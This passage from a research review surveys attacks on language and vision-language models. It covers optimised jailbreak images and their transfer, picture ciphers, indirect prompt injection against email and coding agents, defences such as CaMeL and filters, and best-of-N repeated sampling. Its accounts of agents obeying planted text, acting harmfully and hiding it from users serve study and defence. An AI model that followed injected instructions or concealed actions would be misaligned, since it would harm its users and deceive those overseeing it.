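The sentences contained abuse of particular groups and of humanity in general, but the picture also made the model more likely to help with disinformation and violence. A narrow set of sentences was enough to make the model generally compliant, just as ten examples had been enough with fine-tuning. Even a version that only slightly altered a photograph of a panda raised the rates by 10 to 35 percentage points.

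MiniGPT-4's safeguards were weak to begin with, as the first column shows. The attack also worked on a version of LLaVA, another open vision-language model, built on Llama 2 Chat, which had much more thorough safety training. It raised the share of toxic outputs on a standard set of provocative prompts from 9.2% to 52.3%.

The optimised text did worse than the picture, although it took about 12 times as much computation. Qi and colleagues did not conclude that attacking with pictures is always easier, since better methods for searching through text might close the gap.

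In June 2023, Nicholas Carlini, who had co-written the 2021 agenda, and his colleagues tried the best available text attacks on Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4. The attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time. To find out whether the model was robust or the attacks were weak, the team built test problems on an older model, GPT-2, using brute-force search to make sure each problem had a solution. The stronger attack solved only 11% of them, so its low success rate on Vicuna was poor evidence that the model was safe.

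The team's image attacks succeeded every time on the open vision-language models it tested. The standard for success was low, since the model only had to produce a chosen toxic phrase, but images still did far better than text. The researchers conjectured that better text attacks would do similar damage. Other researchers soon found that text strings optimised on open models also jailbroke GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard.

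These attacks required access to the whole model, from the pixels to the output. The attack in *Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) needed only the vision encoder. It paired vague, innocuous questions with harmless-looking pictures, made so that the encoder represented them almost exactly as it would harmful ones. The language model then combined the two. Three volunteers judged the answers, and the best version of the attack succeeded 87% of the time on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The rate was probably lower on LLaMA-Adapter V2 because that model was worse at understanding pictures, not because it was safer.

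If a company builds a private model around a public encoder, an attacker can study that part of the system without access to the rest. Shayegani and colleagues concluded that developers have to align the whole model, not just how it handles text.

*Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024; first released in September 2023) showed that the method could do more than jailbreak a model. Images could also make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, reveal the user's private text or treat a false statement as true. Each kind of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. Some of these attacks harm the user rather than the developer, so they are more relevant to agents that look at web pages or screens.

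Bailey and colleagues were pessimistic about a quick fix because defences for small pictures had improved slowly. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value, the best defence classified 65.88% of attacked pictures correctly in October 2020 and 70.69% in August 2023. Adversarial training and certification also suit jailbreak pictures poorly, because they assume a small change and a fixed list of labels, and a jailbreak picture needs neither.

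Cleaning the picture before the model received it worked better. When Qi and colleagues added noise to their strongest attack pictures and used an image generator to restore them, the share of toxic outputs fell from about two thirds to roughly its level without an attack. They warned that an adaptive attack, designed to beat this defence, might succeed.

### Do optimised images work on other models?

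An attacker cannot compute gradients for a closed model, so attackers usually optimise an input on an open model and hope that it also works on the closed one. These transfer attacks had often succeeded against image classifiers and text models. The 2023 studies gave some reason to expect the same for models that accept both images and text. A picture that Qi's team optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised LLaVA's share of toxic outputs from 9.2% to 17.9%, though a picture optimised on LLaVA itself raised it to 52.3%.

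*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, on more than 40 open models. The images jailbroke every model they were optimised on, including groups of eight models at once, but had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision encoder or language model with the ones attacked.

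Pictures transferred only between nearly identical models. When two models started from identical components and one was trained on some extra data, a picture optimised on the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. Even further training of the same model on the same data gradually made an old picture useless. An attack on eight close relatives of a target model did transfer strongly, but few attackers have access to eight close relatives of a closed commercial model. Schaeffer and colleagues stressed that their failure to find transferable pictures did not show that none exist.

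A team that included two of the same researchers proposed an explanation for why pictures differ from text in this respect. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) distinguished changes to the data that all models share from changes to a model's internal representation of the data. Words are the same for every language model, but the projector turns a picture into numbers specific to that system before it reaches the language model.

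A simple case shows why this could matter. Suppose a network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is a list of weights. A second network computes exactly the same outputs, but its representation is a rotated copy of the first. Any change to x affects both networks equally. A change δ to the representation adds w · δ to the first network's output and w · Qδ to the second's, where Q is the rotation. If Q is random and the representation has H dimensions, the damage to the second network, as a fraction of the damage to the first, has a typical size of

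√( 2 / (πH) ).

With 4,096 dimensions, this is a little over 1%, and it is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way.

Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so the experiments are stronger evidence. Gupta and colleagues optimised text against pairs of vision-language models. When they tried it on another model, it sometimes worked on every request and sometimes on none. They then skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the numbers that enter the language model directly. These attacks transferred, which suggests that the projector was the main obstacle. This explanation applies best to models that join a separate encoder to a language model. The obstacle may also not last, because some researchers think that the internal representations of large models are becoming more alike.

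Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, have since improved transfer between open models. On a standard set of harmful requests called AdvBench, a picture optimised on one small model raised the average success rate on other models from about 6% with no attack to over 50%. Some of this increase came from the wording that accompanied the picture. In a related test, the success rate was 25% with the wording alone and 58% with the picture added. On three small commercial models, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, the rate was 32%, compared with 20% with no attack, in a test that left out the most harmful requests. This transfer is real but modest, and the results are little guide to how larger models would respond.

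Attacks with the older goal of making a model misdescribe a picture transfer much better between models than images meant to switch off a refusal. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, used open encoders to make small changes to pictures that caused commercial models to misdescribe them. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier attack of this type with reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. One likely reason is that all these models have to recognise the same objects, so their encoders represent what a picture shows in fairly similar ways, while the numerical pattern that switches off a refusal can differ from model to model.

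### When the picture carries the meaning

The other family of attacks avoids the transfer problem by hiding a request in symbols or scenes that any capable model can interpret. The attacker doesn't have to know anything about the model's weights. The model interprets the image correctly but fails to refuse the request.

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (May 2026), Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues tested four attacks of this kind on six recent models. The attacks used coded symbols, altered scenes, altered lettering or picture riddles to convey harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. Each attack had a text version for comparison, though the scene and lettering attacks shared one. Three language models judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful if any of five attempts produced a full and useful answer.

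| Model | Coded symbols: text / picture | Altered scene: text / picture | Altered lettering: text / picture | Riddle: text / picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% / 40.9% | 8.1% / 4.1% | 8.1% / 12.9% | 39.6% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% / 8.2% | 16.9% / 11.5% | 16.9% / 14.4% | 24.5% / 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% / 97.5% | 58.8% / 52.0% | 58.8% / 32.8% | 67.9% / 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% / 14.5% | 19.0% / 45.6% | 19.0% / 48.6% | not given / 6.3% |
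| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% / 86.2% | 29.5% / 35.6% | 29.5% / 51.5% | 51.6% / 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% / 87.4% | 39.0% / 41.1% | 39.0% / 58.1% | 62.3% / 38.4% |

The paper's summary features the result for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the second column. A visual cipher succeeded on 40.9% of requests and the equivalent text cipher on 10.7%. With only one attempt per request, the figures were 15.1% and 4.4%. Both versions contained the same request, so the difference suggests that this model's refusals depended partly on the form of the request.

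It is also the largest gap in the table. The picture version worked better than the text version in only 11 of the 23 comparisons, and the riddles always worked better as text. Azulay and colleagues describe a general gap between text and image safety, but their numbers better fit a narrower claim, that each model has its own weak spots and some models have visual ones. Gemini 3 Flash had trouble with ciphers in both text and pictures, so that weakness is not specific to images.

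*PHANTOM* (June 2026), a dataset of image attacks, shows a similar pattern across 15 models. The attack that worked on most of them did badly against Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Those two models were particularly vulnerable to a different attack, which was less effective against the open models. A model's resistance to one image attack is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

Many of the attacks in Azulay's study failed because the model misread the picture rather than because it refused. More capable models might misread fewer pictures, so some of these attacks could become stronger without any effort from the attackers. However, the harmful answer still comes out as ordinary text, and a small filter that checked only the model's outputs caught most of the successful visual ciphers and rarely flagged a refusal.

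### When does a second channel help the defender?

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended work on multiple sensors and said the extra information could help defenders "box in adversaries". But vision-language models, which take images as a second input channel, became easier to attack because of that addition.

The difference is in how a system combines its channels. Two cameras on a car, pointed at the same road, give redundant views. They should agree about whether there is a stop sign, and the car can slow down if they don't, so an attacker has to fool both. Text and pictures in a chat assistant are usually not redundant. A user who asks "What is this?" and attaches a photograph has supplied two different pieces of information, so the system can't check one against the other. If either channel can lead to a harmful answer, the attacker needs only one that works.

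Suppose that an attack on each of two channels works 20% of the time, independently of the other. Adding the second channel lowers the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if the attacker must fool both, but nearly doubles it to 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) if fooling either one is enough.

Assuming that the cameras fail independently understates the risk if one altered sign can fool both. The calculation can also understate the risk for chat assistants, because an attacker can split a request between text and image. In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, the question was harmless by itself and the picture looked harmless to a person, so a filter that checked each separately could have let both through.

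A defender can still add redundancy deliberately, for example by checking the model's answer with a separate filter. The filter examines the answer the user would see, however the request reached the model. This is similar to the agenda's suggestion, though the agenda proposed comparing one sensor with another.

### How the agenda did

The agenda did not describe images that make a language model ignore its safety training, so this attack does not get the top grade, "named", which requires a description of the attack. The agenda did describe images that make a system misclassify, and images were the main example in the research it drew on.

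Optimised jailbreak images belong in the category "covered by a general principle". The agenda identified the right entry point and advised researchers to drop the assumption that an attack must be a small change. A reader who applied this advice to a vision-language model would have reached the 2023 experiments fairly directly, as Carlini himself did. Hendrycks argued for studying images because they offered practice against the strongest optimisers. That reason also looks good, since text attacks compared badly with image attacks in those experiments.

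The agenda's remarks on limited access also hold up. It suggested that a private model might be defensible against attackers who send no practice queries. Transfer attacks fit this description, and jailbreak images have mostly transferred poorly. The protection seems to come from accidental differences between models rather than from any defence.

Pictures that carry a harmful meaning get the lower grade "touched on in passing". The agenda foresaw that careful prompting might draw harmful content from a language model, and a coded picture is a kind of prompt. However, its advice on visible attacks concerned systems that misinterpret an input. Its robustness section did not address cases where a model correctly interprets an input that contains a request it should refuse.

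The passage on multiple sensors does not justify the phrase "assumed away", because it was about systems such as cars, where the reasoning is sound, and the rest of the advice did not depend on it. But it left out that extra sensors are useful only if they observe the same thing and the system checks whether they agree.

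## How does outside text take control of an agent, and did the agenda foresee it?

An agent reads text that its user did not write, such as emails, web pages and files. If that text contains an instruction, the agent may follow it as though the user had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker only has to leave text where an agent will find it, without retraining the model or sending it a prompt.

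### From a planted sentence to an action

Suppose Maria asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One is a newsletter in which a garden shop asks any AI assistant to list the newsletter first.

1. The assistant's software combines the developer's instructions, a list of tools and Maria's request into one text and gives it to the model.
2. The model replies with a request to open the inbox. Ordinary software fetches the messages and adds them to the same text.
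3. The model reads the whole text, including the newsletter, and chooses its next step.
4. It treats the shop's sentence as part of its task and puts the newsletter at the top. Maria sees a normal summary and has no reason to be suspicious.

The result here is trivial, but an assistant that can also send or delete mail might do those things for the same reason.

The trouble comes in the third step. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that special markers show where the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results begin, but the model processes them all as a single sequence of tokens. It has to learn from training which parts carry authority, because nothing in its design enforces the difference. It can therefore mistake text in a tool result for an instruction, much as badly written database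 software can mistake a customer's entry for a command.

Let u stand for everything the attacker does not control, a for the planted text and C(u, a) for the combined text that the model reads. An attacker who wants the model to produce the output y looks for the text a that maximises

p(y | C(u, a)).

An attacker who plants an email controls only one fragment of the agent's input and usually has to guess the rest, while one who makes a jailbreak picture chooses the whole picture and the question that goes with it.

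In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user and can read the model's replies, whereas in an injection the user is the victim and the attacker may never exchange a word with the model. A jailbreaker also asks for something the model has learned to refuse, but a planted instruction may call for an ordinary action, such as forwarding a file, which is fine if the user wants it and theft if a stranger does. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives only limited protection, because the problem is often who is asking.

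### From GPT-3 to agents

Prompt injection was first reported within a year of the agenda. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), a company called Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022 and published its account that September. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) publicised an example by Riley Goodside the same month. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to output a silly phrase instead, and the model followed it.

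That November, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied such attacks systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They distinguished goal hijacking, which replaces the model's task with another, from prompt leaking, which makes the model reveal the developer's instructions. Simple handwritten text was enough for both. Their paper won the best paper award at a workshop on machine learning safety, so safety researchers noticed the problem early. But the attacks they studied were direct injections, typed by the person using the application.

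Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, asked what would happen if somebody other than the user supplied the instructions. They argued that when a model retrieves outside text, reading it is like running a stranger's code. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page open in a user's browser and followed instructions on it that the user could not see. They also described emails that an assistant would read and then pass on to other people, like a computer worm. The demonstrations showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they worked.

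*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provided a way to measure that. It simulates office, banking, travel and messaging systems, with 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals. Pairing the tasks with the goals in each system gave 629 test cases. A program then checked the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker had succeeded, which avoided relying on a second model that could be manipulated in the same way.

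The best agents of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks on them succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker ones followed the planted instruction but failed to carry it out. Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker controlled more of the text the agent read. Attacks on GPT-4o worked 92% of the time in the messaging system, where much of that text was planted. They rarely worked when the goal was obviously sensitive, such as emailing somebody a security code, so safety training may help in the most blatant cases.

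Debenedetti and colleagues also tested how much an attacker needs to know about the victim. A generic message succeeded against GPT-4o 45.8% of the time. Addressing the user and the model by their correct names raised that rate by only 1.9 percentage points, while using a wrong name roughly halved it.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers made all of these attacks, and people competing for a prize may try harder. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with help from leading AI companies and from government institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded.

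The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools such as email or shopping systems, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. Each scenario fixed the user's request, the place where the participant could plant text, and the harmful action the participant had to make the agent take. The action was always related to the agent's work. In one scenario, the participant had to get an assistant checking for urgent emails to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

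To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it from the user in its final reply. A program checked for the action, and a language model scored the concealment. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks. The organisers required concealment because people tend to read only the final reply. An agent's full record of actions may be available, but it is often too long to check.

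The success rate ranged from 0.5% of all attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, including the rough drafts that participants made while they worked out what to do. But participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes accumulated fairly steadily, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

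Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on what an attacker can do in a single turn, not as the frequency of successful attacks in the real world. Participants could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. The organisers had also asked companies to switch off their filters. The real frequency also depends on how many people try, which no competition can measure.

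"Upper bound" is a little too strong, though, and it seems safer to say that the conditions favoured the attackers in most respects. The concealment rule lowered the rates, since Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the remaining criteria in about 53% of those. An attacker who wants to steal a password may not care whether the victim finds out afterwards. Attacks spread over several turns, which the competition did not allow, might also work better.

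Many successful attacks also worked on other models. One template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The 44 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Optimised jailbreak pictures had mostly failed to transfer, but these attacks used ordinary language, which every model interprets in much the same way. When Hofer and colleagues instead optimised planted text on small open models, the attacks did not transfer to GPT-5.

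### Why attack success rates differ so much

A newer benchmark, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher figures. It tested 19 models on 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server, with 56 kinds of attack planted in places an agent would come across, including file names, configuration files and the output of commands. On average, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, and explicit refusals were very rare. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as legitimate preparation for its task, carried them out, and then finished the user's work, so a user who checked only the result would have been satisfied.

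These rates measure different things:

| Study | What counts as one attempt | What counts as success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A participant's attempt, drafts included | Harmful action, usually also concealed | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| INFUSE | One run of a prepared attack on a long computing task | A language model judges that the attack influenced the agent | 3.2% to 41.9% |
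| AgentDojo banking tasks, as Zhu and colleagues used them | One of four prepared kinds of attack on a small open model | The attack hijacks the agent | 82% to 100% |

The last row comes from Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*. Their tests hijacked Gemma 3 12B every time, whereas the same model's rate in INFUSE was 18.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 1.3% in the competition and 8.4% in INFUSE. The models' ranking can also change. GPT-5 belonged to one of the two most resistant families in the competition, but it did worse than several small open models in INFUSE.

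Whether an attack works also depends on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in their simple test program and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two widely used coding agents. Only 22.4% worked again. Part of this drop may be due to chance, because attacks in the competition also often failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model.

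Some individual figures are unreliable too. The lowest rate in INFUSE, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, came from runs that stopped early because they hit a spending limit. The model that judged success missed 24 of 60 compromises that human reviewers found, in a sample that deliberately included many hard cases. A single rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task, the attacker and the test for success. Comparisons within one study, such as the same agent with and without a defence, are more informative.

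### Warnings, training and filters

The easiest defence is to warn the model. On the INFUSE tasks where agents were most vulnerable, Nguyen and colleagues told agents to follow only the user's original request and repeated this after every step. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Task completion rose by 42 percentage points for one model but fell by 17 for another. Labelling outside text helped less and lowered the second model's task completion by about 18 points.

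Reminding an agent of the user's request does not always prevent hijacking. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the request to Qwen3-14B after it had read outside text, the hijack rate rose by about one point. Debenedetti and colleagues had found the same method fairly effective in AgentDojo, but pointed out that an attacker who expected it could write text to get around it.

Developers can also train a model to ignore planted instructions. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with GPT-3 in 2022. Meta later trained versions of its Llama models for the same purpose, called Meta-SecAlign. In INFUSE, the training lowered attacks' success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% on the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on the larger one. In the competition, the larger version resisted attacks less well than the Claude and GPT models.

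Such training has a drawback when the user wants the agent to act on outside text. In AgentDojo, for example, one user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The agent has to take the amount and the account from the file but ignore a line that tells it to send money somewhere else. A model that has learned to distrust everything in files will be safer but less helpful. An agent that resists an attack may also still fail to finish the user's task. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75% of its INFUSE tasks without an attack and 52.6% with one.

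Filters scan outside text before the agent sees it. The filter in AgentDojo reduced the attacks' success rate to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent became much less useful. In INFUSE, two widely available safety filters lowered the rate only from 58.2% to about 44%. Developers had built them to catch harmful chat messages, and a planted request to change a version number doesn't look like one. Monitoring the model's internal activations may work better. Zhu and colleagues found that hijacked agents complied almost immediately but were unusually uncertain about their choices, and a detector based on these activations identified hijacking with high accuracy.

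### Limiting what planted text can cause

Another approach is to limit what the agent can do when planted text fools the model, as it sometimes will. In the simple version in AgentDojo, the model chooses its tools before it reads anything from outside. If Maria wants a summary, the assistant needs a tool that reads email but not one that sends it. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%. The defense fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or when the user's task already requires the tools that the attacker wants. The second condition held in 17% of the test cases.

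"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (2025), which Carlini co-wrote, proposed a stricter system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send yesterday's meeting notes to Tom, whose address is in his last email. A planning model sees her request but none of her mail, and writes a short program to find the notes, find Tom's email, extract the address, and send the notes. A second model reads the email and extracts the address, but it cannot use tools or send instructions back to the planner, so text in the email cannot add a step to the program.

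An attacker could still plant a false address, so that the intended step sends the notes to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before the program sends anything, CaMeL checks these labels against a set of rules and allows or blocks the action. The protection does not depend on either model noticing the attack.

The design depends on somebody writing good rules, and on tasks that the planner can lay out in advance. If Maria asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's email says, the planner cannot write the program without reading the email. The planner writes in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that some features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where data will flow. The design also can't ensure that the extracted information is true. In an example from Debenedetti and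 colleagues, text planted in a hotel listing makes the model recommend that hotel. This attack needs no extra action, because the attacker only wants a biased answer.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to adapt two designs of this kind for agents that type commands into a computer, but neither measurably reduced successful attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, a defence modelled on CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks from 54% to 31.5%, and one based on another system, Progent, lowered it to 17%. The team checked the agent's commands against fixed rules but left out CaMeL's separate planning and reading models, so this was not a test of CaMeL itself. Still, the result suggests that such rules are hard to write for an agent that can type almost any command, which is much harder to control than a tool that only sends email.

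### Can the model itself solve the problem?

Researchers disagree about whether better training could solve prompt injection. Security researcher Ariel Fogel is pessimistic, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). He argues that the weakness is architectural, because a model that reads everything as one sequence has no reliable way to enforce different levels of authority. He wants companies to focus on limiting the damage a hijacked agent can do. One rule of thumb from Meta is that an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Fogel thinks the rule is useful but incomplete, because some attacks need only two.

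The optimists can cite large differences between models that all read their input as one sequence. Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 at one seventeenth of the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and resistance was only weakly linked to general ability in the competition, so training seems to matter a great deal. Models are also improving. When the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

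A low average success rate still leaves a risk, because an attacker can choose the message that works and an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that developers need system-level protection. Training can probably make these attacks rare, and it may be the only defence available for a hotel recommendation. Payments and private data seem to need rules outside the model until somebody shows that a model can reliably tell an instruction from a quotation. In later tests, adaptive attacks broke many published defences, which is another reason for caution.

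### An assistant, a credit card and no attacker

In the agenda, Hendrycks and his co-authors describe an agent that could do this kind of damage, a digital assistant that knows how to use a credit card to book flights but chooses the wrong destination. They call this a competent error, meaning that the system carries out the wrong routine well. The term would also fit a hijacked agent, but the assistant in their example errs without outside interference, because it has drawn the wrong lesson from its training. The example belongs to the discussion of rare events, and the proposed remedy is to test agents in simulated environments with random shocks, which are unlikely to include a web page that instructs the assistant to book a particular destination.

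The same discussion suggests defending adaptive systems against "poisoned data encountered during deployment". This correctly places the attack during deployment, and is roughly right that it arrives through data the system encounters. However, the remark concerns systems that keep learning, where bad data corrupts what they learn, whereas an injection works even if the model learns nothing from it. The remark does closely fit a later variant that Chu (2026) describes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, in which planted documents enter an agent's long-term memory and influence its behaviour weeks later.

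The agenda's passage on backdoors also comes close to foreseeing this attack. It warns that attackers could upload sentences or code to public websites to control models that later train on them, and that a trigger might lead an agent into a destructive series of actions. It does not cover an agent that reads planted text while working and obeys it.

The cybersecurity section warns that attackers could exploit insecure conventional software to control autonomous AI systems. This anticipates attackers taking control of AI systems, but indirect injection works in the opposite direction. The attacker takes control of the model through text it reads, then uses the model to control the email program or browser, which may be working exactly as intended.

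Hendrycks argued for studying images partly because text attacks were weak, an argument that also applies poorly to this attack. Hofer and colleagues compared a gradient-based method of writing injections with one in which a language model drafts and revises them in ordinary language. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the gradient method succeeded 24.1% of the time and the drafting method 45.2%. Greshake and colleagues had already noted that injection takes little technical skill, and suggested that machine learning security researchers might have neglected it until then.

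The grade "touched on in passing" narrowly fits. The attack is not "absent", because the agenda includes remarks on poisoned data and planted text. The ordinary form of the attack is not "covered by a general principle" either, because no advice in the agenda leads a reader to ask whose instructions an agent is following, though the memory variant could reasonably receive that higher grade. Nor was the attack "assumed away". The agenda mostly considers attackers who feed inputs to the system directly, but its advice does not depend on every other input being trustworthy.

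## How do many weak queries add up to a successful attack, and did the agenda foresee it?

In a repeated-sampling attack, the attacker sends many varied versions of a harmful request until the model answers one. In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers.

A model that rarely fails is not necessarily safe, because an attacker can sample it repeatedly until it fails. Decomposition can work even on a model that never fails, because it gets a harmful result from requests that are not harmful themselves.

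### The arithmetic of asking again

Chat assistants usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Suppose that a request has a chance *p* of getting a harmful answer each time, and that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

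1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model with p = 1% refuses 99 times out of 100 and would look quite safe in a test that sent each request once. But the attacker's chance of success is about 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500.

Better safety training lowers *p*, but the attacker can compensate by trying more times. If a developer cuts *p* from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 690 tries for an even chance of success instead of 69. This helps against someone typing by hand, but much less against a program that sends queries automatically.

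### Why success grows more slowly in practice

The formula describes a single request, but studies report the share of a set of requests on which an attack works. The value of *p* varies within the set, because a model may refuse some requests almost every time and others only some of the time. The attack succeeds on the easy requests after a few tries, so the remaining ones are harder on average.

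Suppose that half of the requests have p = 10% and the other half have p = 0.1%. The average is about 5%, and if every request had that chance, 100 tries would succeed on over 99% of them. With the actual mix, 100 tries succeed on nearly all of the easy requests but only about 10% of the hard ones, or 55% overall. Making 1,000 tries raises the total to only 82%.

The visual cipher that worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same effect. If each attempt had a 15.1% chance of success on every request, five independent attempts would have succeeded on about 56% of requests, but the actual figure was 40.9%.

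Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out how fast success grows if the values of *p* follow a beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, in which the frequency of each value is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1).

The numbers α and β set the shape, and a small α puts many requests close to p = 0. In the simplest case, where α and β are both 1, every value of *p* is equally common. The average of (1 − p)^N is then 1/(N + 1), so about 1% of requests survive 100 tries. More generally, when N is large, the share of requests that survive is roughly

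C × N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. This is a power law, which means that multiplying N by ten always multiplies the surviving share by the same factor. With α = 0.4, that factor is about 0.4, so if 20% of requests survive 100 tries, about 8% survive 1,000. If all the requests had the same *p*, the surviving share would instead fall from 20% to about one in ten million.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

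In December 2024, Hughes, Price and colleagues published the first large study of repeated sampling, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They randomly made superficial changes to 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, such as changing which letters were capitalised, but kept the meaning recognisable. They sent a model up to 10,000 versions of each request and stopped when one produced a harmful answer. A language model judged the answers, and people then reviewed every answer it flagged.

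When the researchers sent each request once in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. With 10,000 versions of each request, the attack succeeded on at least half of the requests for all eight models in the main experiment with text. The researchers also sent requests as pictures of text and as spoken recordings, with up to 7,200 versions of each.

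| Model | Text | Pictures | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not available |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Picture attacks were less effective than text attacks on every model the team tested with both. In the 2023 experiments, optimised pictures had worked better than optimised text, so which input channel is more vulnerable seems to depend on the attack as well as the model.

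Most of the successes took far fewer than 10,000 tries. A hundred versions of each request were enough for 41% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on GPT-4o, where the attempts cost about $9 in total. Repeated sampling also got past special defences, including a commercial one.

On three leading models, 500 varied versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many text requests as 500 copies of the original wording. A likely reason is that each version has its own *p*, so variation gives the attacker a chance of finding a high one. Luck also mattered, because a successful version produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent it again.

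Across text, pictures and speech, the success rate S followed roughly the same law:

−log S = a × N^(−b).

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to each model's results. When S is close to 1, −log S nearly equals the surviving share, 1 − S, so this is the power law from the beta distribution with *b* in place of α. The team fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries on text and used it to predict the result after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually succeeded most often.

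### Can a small test predict a large attack?

Sending thousands of versions of every request is expensive for a developer who wants to test many models. One shortcut is to try each request 100 times, estimate its *p* from the results and put that number into the formula. If a request produces no harmful answers in those 100 tries, its estimated *p* is 0, and the formula predicts that it will never succeed. But its true *p* might be 0.5%, in which case at least one of 1,000 tries would almost certainly succeed.

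Feng, Liu and colleagues avoided this by fitting a beta distribution to all the requests together, which allows for small values of *p* that a short test would miss. They tested three attacks against GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, with two automated judges. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. In one case, the true rate was 92.6%; the shortcut predicted 77.2% and the new method predicted 89.4%.

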